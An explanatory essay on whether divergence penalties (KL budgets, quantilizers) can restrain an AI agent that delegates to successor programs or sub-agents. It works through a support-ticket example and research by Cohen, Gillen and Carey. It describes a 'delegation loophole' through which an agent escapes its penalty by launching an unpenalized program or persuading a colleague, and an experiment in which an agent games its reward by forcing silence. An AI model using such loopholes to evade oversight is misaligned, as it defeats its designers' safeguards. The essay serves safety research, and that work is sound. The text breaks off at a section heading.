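# Does penalizing everything an AI agent causes turn a divergence penalty into an impact measure?

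## The dilemma and the ideas it rests on

A divergence penalty lowers an AI agent's score when the agent behaves differently from a pattern of behavior its designers trust. An impact measure lowers the score when the agent changes the world too much. Designers use both to get useful work out of an agent whose stated goal leaves out some of what they care about.

Divergence penalties and impact measures seem to be separate tools. Designers can calculate a divergence penalty from the agent's own choices, whereas an impact measure requires an estimate of what happens afterwards and what would otherwise have happened. This distinction is harder to maintain once the agent can build or start other systems, because a penalty on the agent's choices may miss most of what those systems do.

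Suppose a company has 1,000 open support tickets and an AI assistant whose job is to clear them. The assistant's score rises with each ticket closed and falls as its behavior departs from that of an experienced human clerk, who reads each ticket and writes a reply. The assistant can work the same way, or it can write a short program that answers all 1,000 tickets, start it, and do nothing more. The program might grant every refund request unread, because customers with refunds seldom write back. The clerk would never do that, but strictly speaking the assistant hasn't done it either, since it only wrote the program and started it.

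### Staying close to a base policy

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible output in each situation. The base policy is the trusted one, from which designers measure the agent's divergence. In the example, it is the clerk's way of working. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes penalizing this divergence as the standard safeguard in reinforcement learning, the method of training an agent by reward. It reports that all the leading language models at the time were trained with such a penalty, with a purely predictive model as the base policy.

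The usual yardstick is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For an agent's policy $\pi$ and a base policy $\pi_0$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where $y$ runs over the possible outputs. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose the clerk answers a certain sort of complaint with an apology 90% of the time and a refund 10% of the time, while the assistant does each half the time. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats. Swapping the two policies gives 0.37, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Cohen and colleagues offer a helpful reading of it: if an observer were wondering whether the agent or the base policy had produced some outputs, and the agent had, the divergence is the amount of evidence for that fact the observer could expect to get.

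The penalty is severe for outputs that the base policy almost never produces, and infinite for outputs to which it gives zero probability. An assistant that always does what the clerk does once in a thousand times incurs a penalty of ln 1,000, about 6.9 nats, each time. The penalty also accumulates when a model produces outputs one after another. The total divergence is the expected sum of the divergences at each step, so half a nat on each of 1,000 tickets adds up to about 500 nats.

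In practice, the base policy is often a model trained to imitate people the designers trust, and staying close to the model doesn't guarantee staying close to the people. Cohen and colleagues show this with a small example. Suppose the clerk never deletes a complaint, but the imitation deletes one 0.5% of the time because its training data couldn't rule it out. An assistant that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the clerk. This problem is serious but separate from the dilemma about delegation, which arises even if the base policy reproduces the clerk perfectly. It is simplest to assume that it does.

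Designers then put reward and penalty together. With $R$ for the reward and $\lambda$ for the weight on the penalty, the agent maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the short derivation of the best policy. Setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero, under the condition that the probabilities sum to one, yields

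$$\pi^*(y)\propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\lambda}.$$

So the agent starts from the base policy's probabilities and shifts them toward actions that earn more reward. The protection depends heavily on the weight $\lambda$. If a refund earns one point and an apology none, a clerk whose refund rate is 10% under the base policy will give refunds 23% of the time at $\lambda=1$, 45% at $\lambda=0.5$ and more than 99.9% at $\lambda=0.1$.

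A quantilizer limits divergence differently. It ranks the base policy's options by estimated utility, keeps the top fraction $q$, and samples from those in proportion to their original probabilities. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as a replacement for agents that always pick the best-scoring option. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), suggests weighting the options by how likely a human is to choose them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to drawing at random from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple. The draw is very likely safe, even though nobody has inspected each apple.

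The exact limit, as Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, states it, is

$$Q(a)\le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

where $D(a)$ is the base policy's probability of option $a$ and $Q(a)$ the quantilizer's. At $q=0.1$ no option becomes more than ten times as likely as it was, and a guarantee about expected harm follows from that. At $q=1$ the quantilizer simply imitates the base policy; as $q$ shrinks toward zero it turns into an ordinary maximizer over whatever the base policy might do. The limit also caps the KL divergence at $\ln(1/q)$, which is 2.3 nats for $q=0.1$. Quantilizers therefore belong with the divergence penalties here, and the question of what to count arises for them too.

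### Descendants and measures of impact

A causal graph is a drawing in which each variable is a point and an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects. In the ticket example, arrows run from the assistant's command to the program, from the program to each of the 1,000 replies, and from each reply to what the customer does next. Further arrows lead to the company's refund bill and next month's hiring. Everything that can be reached from the assistant's output by following the arrows forward is a causal descendant of that output. Tickets that arrived before the assistant began are not descendants, because nothing it does can alter them. The program is a special kind of descendant called a successor, which is a system that the agent builds, launches or programs and that then acts.

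Most descendants also have other causes. Next month's hiring depends on the refund bill, but also on the budget, the season and the department head's mood. The graph shows that the assistant's output makes some difference to hiring, but not how large that difference is or whether anyone would hold the assistant responsible for it.

Impact measures deal with descendants directly. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, break the problem into a baseline, which is the world used for comparison; a deviation measure, which turns the difference from that world into a number; and a model of the world with which the agent estimates both. They describe three baselines. Writing $s_t$ for the state of the world at time $t$ and $T_\varnothing$ for one step in which the agent does nothing, these are

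- the initial state, $s^b_t=s_0$, or the world as it was when the agent started;
- initial inaction, $s^b_t=T^t_\varnothing(s_0)$, or the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted;
- future inaction, $s^b_{t+\tau}=T^\tau_\varnothing(s_t)$, or the world as it would become if the agent stopped now.

One deviation measure they review is the largest expected gap between actual and baseline values across many features of the world. In the example, the features could be the number of open tickets and the number of refunds. By evening the assistant has cleared the inbox, so the gap in open tickets is 1,000 when measured from the initial state. If human colleagues would have cleared 200 without the assistant, the gap from initial inaction is 800. Under future inaction, the comparison restarts at each step, so answering the next ticket makes a gap of one.

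All three figures penalize the assistant for doing its job. The designers accept this and weigh the penalty against the value of the task. Naiff and Goel write the combined objective as $V-\mu P$, where $V$ is success at the task, $P$ is the impact penalty and $\mu$ is the penalty's weight. If $\mu$ is too high, the agent does nothing, and if it is too low, the penalty doesn't restrain the agent.

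The dilemma depends on the difference between a base policy and a baseline, which are easy to confuse. A base policy describes behavior, such as how the clerk answers a ticket, while a baseline describes a world, such as how the inbox, the customers and the company's accounts would stand on Friday. Even a full description of the clerk's habits doesn't determine which hypothetical Friday to compare with the actual one.

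### Where the problem comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, set out the central demand in *Mild optimization*, a reference entry about agents that complete a task without straining for ever higher scores. Such an agent, asked to paint one car pink, does so and stops. An obvious way to build it is to let it accept any plan that is good enough, but replacing itself with a system that optimizes as hard as possible may also be a good enough plan, and an easy one. Yudkowsky notes that people are prone to the same thing, since a sufficiently capable person gets lazy at some point and builds a machine to do the work.

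Yudkowsky requires that building a second artificial general intelligence that optimizes hard not count as mild, however little effort it takes the first. Building a second one that is itself mild could count as mild. He extends the requirement to "daemons", optimizers that arise inside a system under strong selection. The standard example, in Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, is natural selection, which produced brains that then pursued their own goals. If an agent deliberately sets up conditions in which daemons arise, their optimizing should count against the agent too.

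The demand concerns how hard an agent optimizes, not how far it departs from a clerk, but the same problem arises, because an action that is small by the agent's own measure can start a process that is large by that measure. The entry also gives an example that shows why it is hard to list the processes that matter. A thermostat holds one part of the world at a chosen temperature, so building one already adds some optimization to the environment, and there is no obvious point between a thermostat and a second intelligence at which to start counting.

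MIRI recognized the objection when it announced the quantilizer, and replied that an agent will avoid delegating to a maximizer if doing so is bizarre under its base distribution. This reply depends entirely on the base policy, and works to the extent that trusted people rarely do anything resembling delegation. Writing a small program resembles delegation, and office clerks with some knowledge of spreadsheets do it fairly often.

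Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, stated the other half of the problem in a comment on *infrafunctions and robust optimization*, a post by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor. An infrafunction, in the sense used there, is a set of utility functions, and the agent plans for whichever member of the set would be worst for it. The post explains quantilizers in these terms. Suppose the agent has a utility function $U$ that it knows to be faulty, and believes only that the true one, $V$, differs from it by at most $\varepsilon$ on average over the options that the base policy $\nu$ would produce:

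$$\int |U-V|\,d\nu\le\varepsilon.$$

Then $V$ may be disastrous wherever the base policy rarely goes, and the best response is to quantilize, which means spreading one's choices over the top of the base policy's range.

Gillen's comment first supposes that this bound holds. Delegation is then no special danger, because any policy that builds a harmful optimizer must have had very little probability to begin with; otherwise the average error would have exceeded $\varepsilon$. But the bound is hard to get, because simple distributions over policies don't separate those that create optimizers from those that don't, and policies that create an optimizer make up most of those left at the top of the ranking.

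Gillen therefore considers whether the caution should apply to policies (the agent's own way of choosing) or to histories (the whole course of events that results). A rule over histories can cover successors, either by treating their actions like the agent's own or by treating unfamiliar states of the world as dangerous whoever brings them about. But it also gives the agent a reason to stop humans from doing things that lead to unfamiliar worlds. A rule over policies gives no such reason, except where stopping people would itself be out of bounds, but it doesn't directly constrain successors. In the ticket example, a supervisor might decide to try a new refund scheme. Next month's records would then look unlike any the clerk produced, so under a rule over histories the assistant would score better if it talked the supervisor out of the scheme.

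Gillen thought this disadvantage was probably unavoidable, because a rule that robustly covers successors' actions easily extends to all consequences. Gillen offered this judgment in a comment, without proof.

### The dilemma in five premises

Put together, the two halves make an argument.

1. A divergence penalty counts either the agent's outputs alone or their causal descendants too.
2. If it counts the outputs alone, delegation stays cheap: the assistant incurs the cost of one unusual command, however many tickets the program then answers and however it answers them.
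3. If it counts all descendants, it needs a baseline for the world, because "different from the clerk" has to become "different from how things would have gone".
4. Such a baseline brings rewards for offsetting (undoing the effects of one's own actions to get back to the baseline), charges for the ripple effects that every action has, and an arbitrary choice among possible baselines.
5. No rule that counts only some of the descendants is stable.

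A divergence penalty therefore either leaves the delegation loophole open or takes on the problems of an impact measure. The loophole here is any way for an agent to use a successor to produce, with little or no penalty, a result that would be heavily penalized if the agent produced it itself.

Premise 1 only divides up the cases. Premises 2, 3 and 4 need amending before they are true, and premise 3 needs the most. Premise 5 covers every possible rule, but the evidence for it comes from particular rules that people have tried or suggested.

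In premise 5, a counting rule is a stable position if a capable agent cannot evade it by delegating and it does not grow to cover all effects. Each condition has its own test.

A rule fails the leak test if the agent can get the same result without it being counted. The test assumes the agent looks for the route with the smallest penalty, so closing the first route anyone thinks of is not enough to pass. If a rule penalizes launching programs, the assistant might instead talk a colleague into running one. Naiff and Goel make the general point that an agent that cannot build a successor may be able to persuade a human to do its bidding.

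The spread test checks whether the rule penalizes ordinary dealings with people. For example, a customer reads a correct reply, withdraws a complaint and tells a friend. A supervisor sees an empty inbox and moves two clerks to another team. Both events are descendants of the assistant's output, and both are the kind of result the company wanted from it. If the rule penalizes them, the assistant does better when its work makes no difference to anyone.

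A rule can fail both tests at once. A penalty on every effect that passes through text the assistant writes, and on nothing else, would penalize the effect of a helpful reply on the customer who reads it but miss a program that the assistant starts by clicking a button. The hardest cases involve other people, because both tests apply there. A stable rule would have to penalize persuading a colleague to run the program, which is a leak, but not telling the same colleague that such a program exists, which is usually ordinary office talk.

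## Counting only the agent's own outputs

The narrowest counting rule penalizes the assistant only for the text it writes and the commands it gives, not for what follows from them. According to Premise 2, the penalty for delegating then stays small. This is true in the ticket example, but the penalty depends on how often the clerk would have delegated in the same way, which the premise leaves out.

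### The cost of launching a program

Suppose the clerk, facing a full inbox, would write and start a program to answer it one time in 1,000. An assistant that is certain to do this diverges from the clerk by 6.9 nats. If the assistant instead answers all 1,000 tickets itself, in an unusual style that adds half a nat per ticket, it diverges by 500 nats. A limit of 10 nats for the whole job therefore allows the program but forbids the unusual style.

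The 6.9 nats cover only a program of the sort the clerk might write. A program that grants every refund request without reading it is rarer. If one in 20 of the clerk's programs would work that way, choosing one adds ln 20, or 3.0 nats, and the total of 9.9 nats still fits the budget. If only one in 50 would, the total is 10.8 nats, which exceeds the budget. So the penalty offers some protection against strange programs, but it depends on how unlikely the clerk would be to write the program's text, not on how many tickets the program answers.

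| What the assistant does | Divergence in nats |
|---|---|
| Answers 1,000 tickets exactly as the clerk would | 0 |
| Launches a program of the clerk's usual sort | 6.9 |
| Launches a program that refunds everyone unread | 9.9 |
| Answers 1,000 tickets in a style that costs 0.5 nats each | 500 |
| Refunds all 1,000 customers by hand | 2,303 |

The last row assumes that the clerk refunds 10% of tickets, so each certain refund adds ln 10 nats of divergence. An assistant that works by hand and spreads its 10 nats evenly has 0.01 nats per ticket, which is enough to raise the refund rate from 10% to about 14.5%, or 45 more refunds than the clerk would give. With the same 10 nats, the program gives 900 more than the clerk would.

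Designers who set a weight $\lambda$ instead of a budget face the same difficulty. Suppose each closed ticket earns one point, the clerk's way of working closes 600 of the 1,000, and the refund program closes them all. The best policy then multiplies the program's odds by $e^{400/\lambda}$. At $\lambda=50$ the assistant launches it about 13% of the time, and at $\lambda=30$ about 97%. With 10,000 tickets the gain is ten times larger, so the designers need $\lambda=500$ to get back to 13%. At that weight, one extra point makes an answer only 0.2% more likely relative to its rival, so the assistant learns almost nothing from its reward.

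Cohen and colleagues ran into this trade-off when they trained a language model with a constant penalty. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer restrained it. A penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from getting started. They switched to a fixed budget for each episode, built into the model's architecture.

### What the guarantee covers

A defender of divergence penalties can reply that a limit on outputs also limits what the outputs lead to. Carey states the quantilizer's limit for single options, $Q(a)\le D(a)/q$, but it extends to any event in the world. Let $E$ be the event and $P(E\mid a)$ the chance that it follows option $a$. That chance is the same whether the clerk or the quantilizer picked $a$, so

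$$P_Q(E)=\sum_a Q(a)\,P(E\mid a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a D(a)\,P(E\mid a)=\frac{P_D(E)}{q}.$$

The event can be any distance downstream, such as "the assistant builds a harmful successor" or "a program that the assistant started empties the refund account next spring". Nobody has to predict the event, list the successors or choose a baseline for the world. If the event has one chance in a million under the base policy, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ brings it about with probability at most one in 10,000. According to MIRI's summary of Jessica Taylor's original paper, relying on a 0.01-quantilizer has at most 100 times the expected cost of relying on the base distribution, and quantilizing is the best strategy among those that respect such a limit.

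In the ticket example, the refund program had a base probability of one in 20,000. A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ launches it at most 0.5% of the time. It could launch the program for certain only if $q$ were as small as one in 20,000, which corresponds to the same 9.9 nats as before.

The mathematics behind the delegation loophole is sound, and the error is more likely to be in the designers' estimate of what the base policy would do. Someone who has watched the clerk work by hand might put the chance of 1,000 refunds in a row at $0.1^{1000}$, but the actual chance is about one in 20,000 because the clerk can also write programs. The most likely route to an outcome largely determines its base rate, and for large outcomes that route is often delegation. Premise 2 therefore needs amending. The penalty for delegation is low to the extent that the base policy would delegate too, and a very rare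 form of delegation can still incur a high penalty.

A KL budget gives a weaker guarantee than a quantilizer. If an agent raises an event's probability from $\varepsilon$ to $p$, and its total divergence is at most $B$, then

$$p\ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon}\le B,$$

because sorting all outcomes into "$E$ happens" and "$E$ doesn't happen" can only lower the divergence. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, a single nat allows $p$ to reach about 9.5%, and ten nats allow about 76%. A quantilizer whose divergence can't exceed one nat has $q=0.37$, and it could raise the same event only to 2.7 in a million. The gap arises because KL divergence is an average. An agent can act like the clerk nine times in ten and spend the whole budget on the tenth, whereas a quantilizer has to respect its limit for each option separately.

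Total variation distance can be a worse measure than KL divergence. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. A limit of 0.05 on this distance would let the assistant launch the refund program 5% of the time even if the clerk would never launch it. A finite KL divergence rules this out, because any outcome that is impossible under the clerk's policy stays impossible under the assistant's. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are the ones that maximize the flawed reward, even when the base policy is perfectly trustworthy.

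### Choosing afresh at every step

The quantilizer's bound applies to a single choice. An agent that answers a series of tickets might rank its options again for each ticket and draw from the top fraction $q$. Each draw can multiply a probability by up to $1/q$, so after $T$ steps the factor can reach $q^{-T}$. With $q=0.9$, the agent discards only the worst tenth of its options at each step, but after 100 steps the factor can reach about 38,000, and a one-in-a-million chance could rise to nearly 4%. MIRI notes that Taylor's paper already found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

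The worst case arises only when every step makes the event more likely. If the assistant can launch its program with a single command, and earlier steps don't make that command more likely, then $q=0.9$ raises the chance of a launch by only about a ninth. A successor that the assistant assembles over 100 steps is more worrying, because each step may be only slightly unusual for the clerk while the whole sequence is very unusual. Holding the total factor at 100 over 1,000 tickets would require a $q$ of about 0.995 at each step. The assistant would then discard only half a percent of its options, making it little more than a copy of the clerk.

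Designers can avoid the growth by having the agent rank whole policies once, at the start. Jeremy Gillen pointed out that such an agent can still act one step at a time. It samples each action from the quantilizer's distribution over complete policies, conditional on its earlier actions, and the original bound still holds. The hard part is obtaining a base distribution over complete policies and ranking those policies.

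Carey tried something close to this on three simulated tasks (a car between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball game), using recordings of people playing. Each task had a flawed reward and a true score. In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better on the true score than agents that maximized the flawed reward. They did substantially better than plain imitation of the players only on the hopping robot, at $q=0.01$, and somewhat worse on the other two.

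The recordings for these tasks are also too few to establish that a harmful event is as rare as one in a million. The largest set held 3,835 runs. If a harmful event appears in none of them, the usual 95% limit puts its rate below about one in 1,300. The quantilizer's guarantee is exact, but at $q=0.01$ this limit gives a bound of nearly 8%, compared with one in 10,000 for a rate of one in a million.

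### Would a quantilizer build a maximizer?

In an argument about delegation, Gillen applies this arithmetic to an agent's own safeguards. Gillen calls an agent reflectively stable if it almost never follows a plan that gets around its safeguard indirectly, such as by building an optimizer that lacks the safeguard. Suppose the agent's utility function is wrong by at most 0.001 on average over the base policy's choices, and would overrate a policy that builds a harmful optimizer by 1,000. The base policy can then choose such policies with a total probability of at most 0.001/1,000, or one in a million. A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ would choose one of them with a probability of at most one in 10,000.

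*Embedded Agency* gives the general form of this calculation. If the average error is $c$ and the agent keeps the top fraction $f$, it overrates its choice by at most $c/f$ in expectation, because in the worst case all of the error is in the part it kept. But *Embedded Agency* also gives a reason to doubt that quantilizing would survive delegation, which is that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its method when it improves itself or builds new agents. *Mild optimization* is more favorable, and argues that a quantilizer, unlike an agent that accepts any good-enough plan, is not indifferent to becoming a maximizer.

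These assessments are compatible if one separates the ranking from the base distribution. The ranking does not penalize a maximizing successor and may well place it near the top. Only the successor's rarity under the base policy keeps the agent from building one. If the trusted people build cautious and reckless agents equally often, the quantilizer will favor whichever kind scores better on the flawed utility function.

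Gillen's own objection is that simple distributions over policies don't separate out the ones that build optimizers. Suppose one policy in 10,000 builds an optimizer, and nearly all of these outscore every other policy. A quantilizer that keeps the top 1% would choose one of them about 1% of the time. If the designers want better performance and keep only the top 0.01%, it would almost always choose one. The error bound was false from the start, because the base distribution contained too many harmful policies.

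The designers could use a narrower base distribution that contains only things the clerk has been seen to do. Gillen thought this would restrict the agent's abilities too much. Gillen also doubted that anyone could learn that a base policy is safe on average without running it many times, which would also sample its most dangerous behavior. Gillen suggested drawing simple, conservative boundaries around familiar policies and states of the world, and letting the agent assume the worst beyond them. But boundaries around states bring back the incentive to stop people from changing the world. The stability argument is convincing, but it depends on a fact about the base policy that designers have no ready way to establish.

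### Calling a system that already exists

Few clerks build powerful optimizers, but sending a request to an existing one is ordinary office work. In *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests how well language models direct groups of other agents, the directing model, called the orchestrator, creates an agent with a single "spawn agent" action that specifies the new agent's role, model, tools and instructions.

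If the clerk hands work to an AI system on half of all days, an assistant that always does so diverges by ln 2, about 0.7 nats. Most of the rest of the penalty comes from how the request is written. A request that the clerk would write one time in 1,000 adds 6.9 nats, while one in the clerk's usual words adds nothing. The penalty doesn't count anything the other system does with the request, even if it takes thousands of steps. MIRI's reply that delegating to a maximizer would be "bizarre" doesn't help here, because the clerk often delegates to an AI system.

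The event bound still holds for such calls. If the clerk's requests lead to serious harm once in a million days, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ causes it at most once in 10,000 days. But the clerk's rate depends on the system that receives the requests. If the vendor replaces that system overnight with a much stronger one, the chance of harm under both policies may rise a great deal, even though the clerk's habits and the assistant's divergence stay the same. Records from before the change don't show the new rate. A penalty on outputs keeps the assistant about as safe as the clerk would be in its place, which is less reassuring when the clerk would also be using a tool nobody understands.

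### When the base policy is a learned imitation

Everything so far assumes a base policy that reproduces the clerk perfectly. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption, and their main result greatly weakens the reply from rarity. The result concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how the trusted people act and gives more weight to those with shorter programs.

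Their Theorem 1 applies to any utility function and any kind of event that has never happened before. Once the event occurs, for any target score below the maximum, some policy exceeds the target while its divergence from the imitator stays below a limit. The limit is set by the lengths of the shortest programs that specify the utility function, the event and a number related to the target score, plus a small constant. This result holds regardless of how safely the trusted people behaved.

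The proof pairs each hypothesis about the people with a twin that makes the same predictions until the new event, then predicts near-optimal pursuit of the utility function. If describing the switch takes $\Delta$ extra bits, the twin starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original, and no data before the event can change this ratio. The imitator therefore always assigns a probability of at least about $2^{-\Delta}$ to people starting to maximize the utility function after the event. An agent can act as the twins predict with a total divergence from the imitator of at most $\Delta$ bits, or $0.69\Delta$ nats. If the switch takes 500 bits, the divergence is at most about 350 nats over the rest of the agent's life.

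More training data helps very little. It makes simple new events scarcer, but the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so the agent can wait for that event.

Applied to delegation, the theorem suggests that learned base policies will be unreliable in exactly the cases where the reply from rarity depends on them. An imitator in an unfamiliar situation tends not to rule out actions with short descriptions, and "start a system that maximizes the score" is a short description. If the clerk would start such a system one time in a billion but the imitator puts the rate at one in 1,000, the penalty for starting it drops from 20.7 nats to 6.9.

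Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model. An agent wrote the teacher's lines in a chat, Mixtral wrote the student's, and a second model rewarded the agent for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Mixtral was also the base policy. Each conversation was 256 tokens (pieces of words) long, with a total divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats.

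The 20-nat agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half a point, and when both sides stayed silent, many such replies fit into one conversation. The agent used much of its allowed divergence at the start to establish the silence, and could then maintain it with very little more. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. The 10-nat agent moved in the same direction with moderate success. GPT-3.5 Turbo, acting as judge, preferred the unmodified model's conversations to the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time and to the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time.

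A budget of 10 nats is enough for an agent to always do something that the base policy does about once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." The agent therefore probably diverged from real people by more than 10 nats while staying within 10 nats of the model that imitates them. When conversations were longer but the total budget was the same, silence was about as frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

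The experiment doesn't test that step of the theory, because the agent had no successor to launch and its silence was simple for some reason other than being optimal. But as with the ticket program, the agent incurred a penalty at the start and then almost none during long stretches of unusual behavior.

Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps the hypotheses about the people that remain plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses put the chance of launching a program at one in 100, one in 1,000 and zero, the imitator uses zero, and an assistant with a finite budget can never launch a program. The lowest probabilities usually sum to less than one, and the imitator asks a human for help with the remaining probability. If the true description of the people is among these hypotheses, which the method can ensure with high probability,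 the imitator never gives an action more probability than the people would. Any policy within 10 nats of the imitator is then within 10 nats of the people.

Nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator, or a close approximation, for a large model. The requests for help should become rare, since the sum of their cubed probabilities over all time is finite. Even a perfect version would only restore the protection that the real clerk provides. If the real clerk launches a program one time in 1,000, a 10-nat budget still allows the assistant to launch it with certainty.

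*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) uses similar caution to estimate harm directly. For each theory of the world, it multiplies the theory's current weight by the chance of harm under that theory. It then takes the largest product and divides it by a constant. With high probability, the result is at least as large as the true chance of harm at every step. Such a bound would cover a dangerous call to an outside system, but designers would first have to specify which events in the world count as harm, which a penalty on outputs doesn't require.

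### What current training counts

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models were trained with a KL penalty. Methods published in 2026 are more mixed. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points to two 2025 results in which large reasoning models were trained successfully without one. In one, Yu and colleagues deliberately removed the penalty, arguing that a large divergence from the starting model is acceptable when it supports better reasoning. The 2026 paper also calls KL control a last-resort hedge, because it limits the damage from a faulty reward but doesn't repair the reward.

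Several methods for training agents that use tools over many turns also leave out the KL term. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective with its KL term but sets the term's weight to zero, following other recent work. *ToolAnchor* (2026), whose agents can take up to 100 turns, lists a KL coefficient of 0.00. But *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) keeps a KL term in its objective, and *APEX-Searcher* (2026) trains its planning agent with a coefficient of 0.01. If a coefficient of 0.01 applied to the total divergence, the penalty for launching the ticket program would be 0.07 points.

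Some KL terms don't refer to a trusted policy. In one set of experiments, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) penalizes divergence from a recent snapshot of the agent itself to keep training stable. Without this penalty, the comparison method collapsed when rewards were sparse. But because the snapshot is updated as the agent changes, the penalty doesn't keep the agent close to any trusted policy, and many small changes can still add up to a large one.

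When a method does keep a KL term to a fixed reference model, the standard calculation covers only the agent's own text. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the penalty by comparing the log-probabilities that the model and the reference model assign to each token the model produces, then adding up the differences. This sum leaves out the tokens produced by any sub-agent the agent launches.

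The accounting can leave out an agent's successors entirely, as it did in the training of Kimi K2.5. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, reports in *Kimi K2.5* (2026) that it trained the model as an orchestrator, which creates sub-agents and assigns them tasks. It froze the sub-agents during this training and left everything they did out of the optimization objective. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes Kimi K2.5 as the only public industrial case in its collection that explicitly discloses reinforcement learning of the orchestrator. The survey gives K2.5's reported scale as up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps, and the figures for the later K2.6 as 300 and 4,000.

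*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) masks out all text from tools and other agents during optimization. This makes technical sense because training can adjust only the probabilities of tokens that the orchestrator itself chooses. The reward, however, depends on whether the final answer is correct, and so on the work of everything the orchestrator called. It also includes a bonus for running subtasks in parallel. If developers added an ordinary KL term to such a system, the orchestrator would be rewarded for the results of the agents it called but penalized only for divergence in its own instructions.

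This kind of training also changes what counts as unusual, because a model that has learned to delegate in most tasks may later become the reference model for another round. If the reference model delegates 80% of the time, the penalty for always delegating is 0.2 nats. The company was protected from its clerk's occasional program because such programs were rare. By then that rarity would have mostly disappeared, and only unusual instructions would still incur a large penalty.

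Adding the successors' text to the sequence on which developers calculate the divergence would not be enough. The objective in *Learning When Not to Act* comes close to doing this, because its output sequence may contain the results that tools return. But a tool's reply to a given request is equally likely whichever policy sent the request, so the reply's probability cancels out of the ratio and the reply adds nothing to the penalty.

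## Adding descendants to the same divergence

Customers, colleagues and servers, like tools, mostly respond to a given message in the same way whoever sends it. If designers extend an ordinary KL penalty from the assistant's outputs to all the causal descendants of those outputs, and describe each descendant as it really behaves, the penalty stays exactly the same. So penalizing everything the agent causes, taken literally, doesn't produce an impact measure or close the delegation loophole.

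### Why the extra terms cancel

Let $A$ be the agent's outputs and $D$ all their descendants (and no longer a quantilizer's base probabilities). Write $P_\pi$ for the probabilities of everything that happens when the agent does the job, and $P_0$ for the same when the base policy does it. The chain rule for KL divergence splits the total in two:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P_\pi(A,D)\,\|\,P_0(A,D)\big)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_\pi(D\mid a)\,\|\,P_0(D\mid a)\big).$$

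The last term compares what follows a particular reply when the assistant wrote it with what follows the same reply when the clerk wrote it. The customer reads the same words either way, so the two distributions are equal and the term is zero. Written out in full, the shared factor $P(d\mid a)$ cancels:

$$\sum_{a,d}\pi(a)P(d\mid a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)\,P(d\mid a)}{\pi_0(a)\,P(d\mid a)}=\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

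*Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) uses a finer version of this split to trace changes in business figures, such as stock levels, to their causes. Each variable in a causal graph has a mechanism, the rule by which it responds to its direct causes. The divergence between two joint distributions is then a sum with one term per mechanism, and a mechanism that hasn't changed contributes zero. Only the mechanism that chooses the outputs differs between the clerk's world and the assistant's.

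The assistant may also ask a customer a question and act on the answer, so some descendants come before some outputs. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) study this case in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, for language models that talk with users or call tools. They prove that the divergence between whole conversations equals the expected sum of the divergences at the agent's turns. Cohen and colleagues use a variant that takes the worst sequence of observations instead of the average, so designers don't need to estimate how customers will answer.

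In such exchanges, the divergence of "the outputs alone" has to mean the divergence of the outputs given what the agent has seen. Suppose half the customers with a certain complaint have a valid claim. The clerk refunds 90% of the valid claims and 10% of the others, while the assistant refunds 10% of the valid claims and 90% of the others. Each refunds half the customers, so a bare list of refunds shows no divergence, but given the customers' answers the divergence is 1.76 nats per ticket. A penalty calculated turn by turn already includes these 1.76 nats. *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the general identity that the joint divergence equals the divergence of the bare actions plus terms that are never negative.

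### Why a successor is no exception

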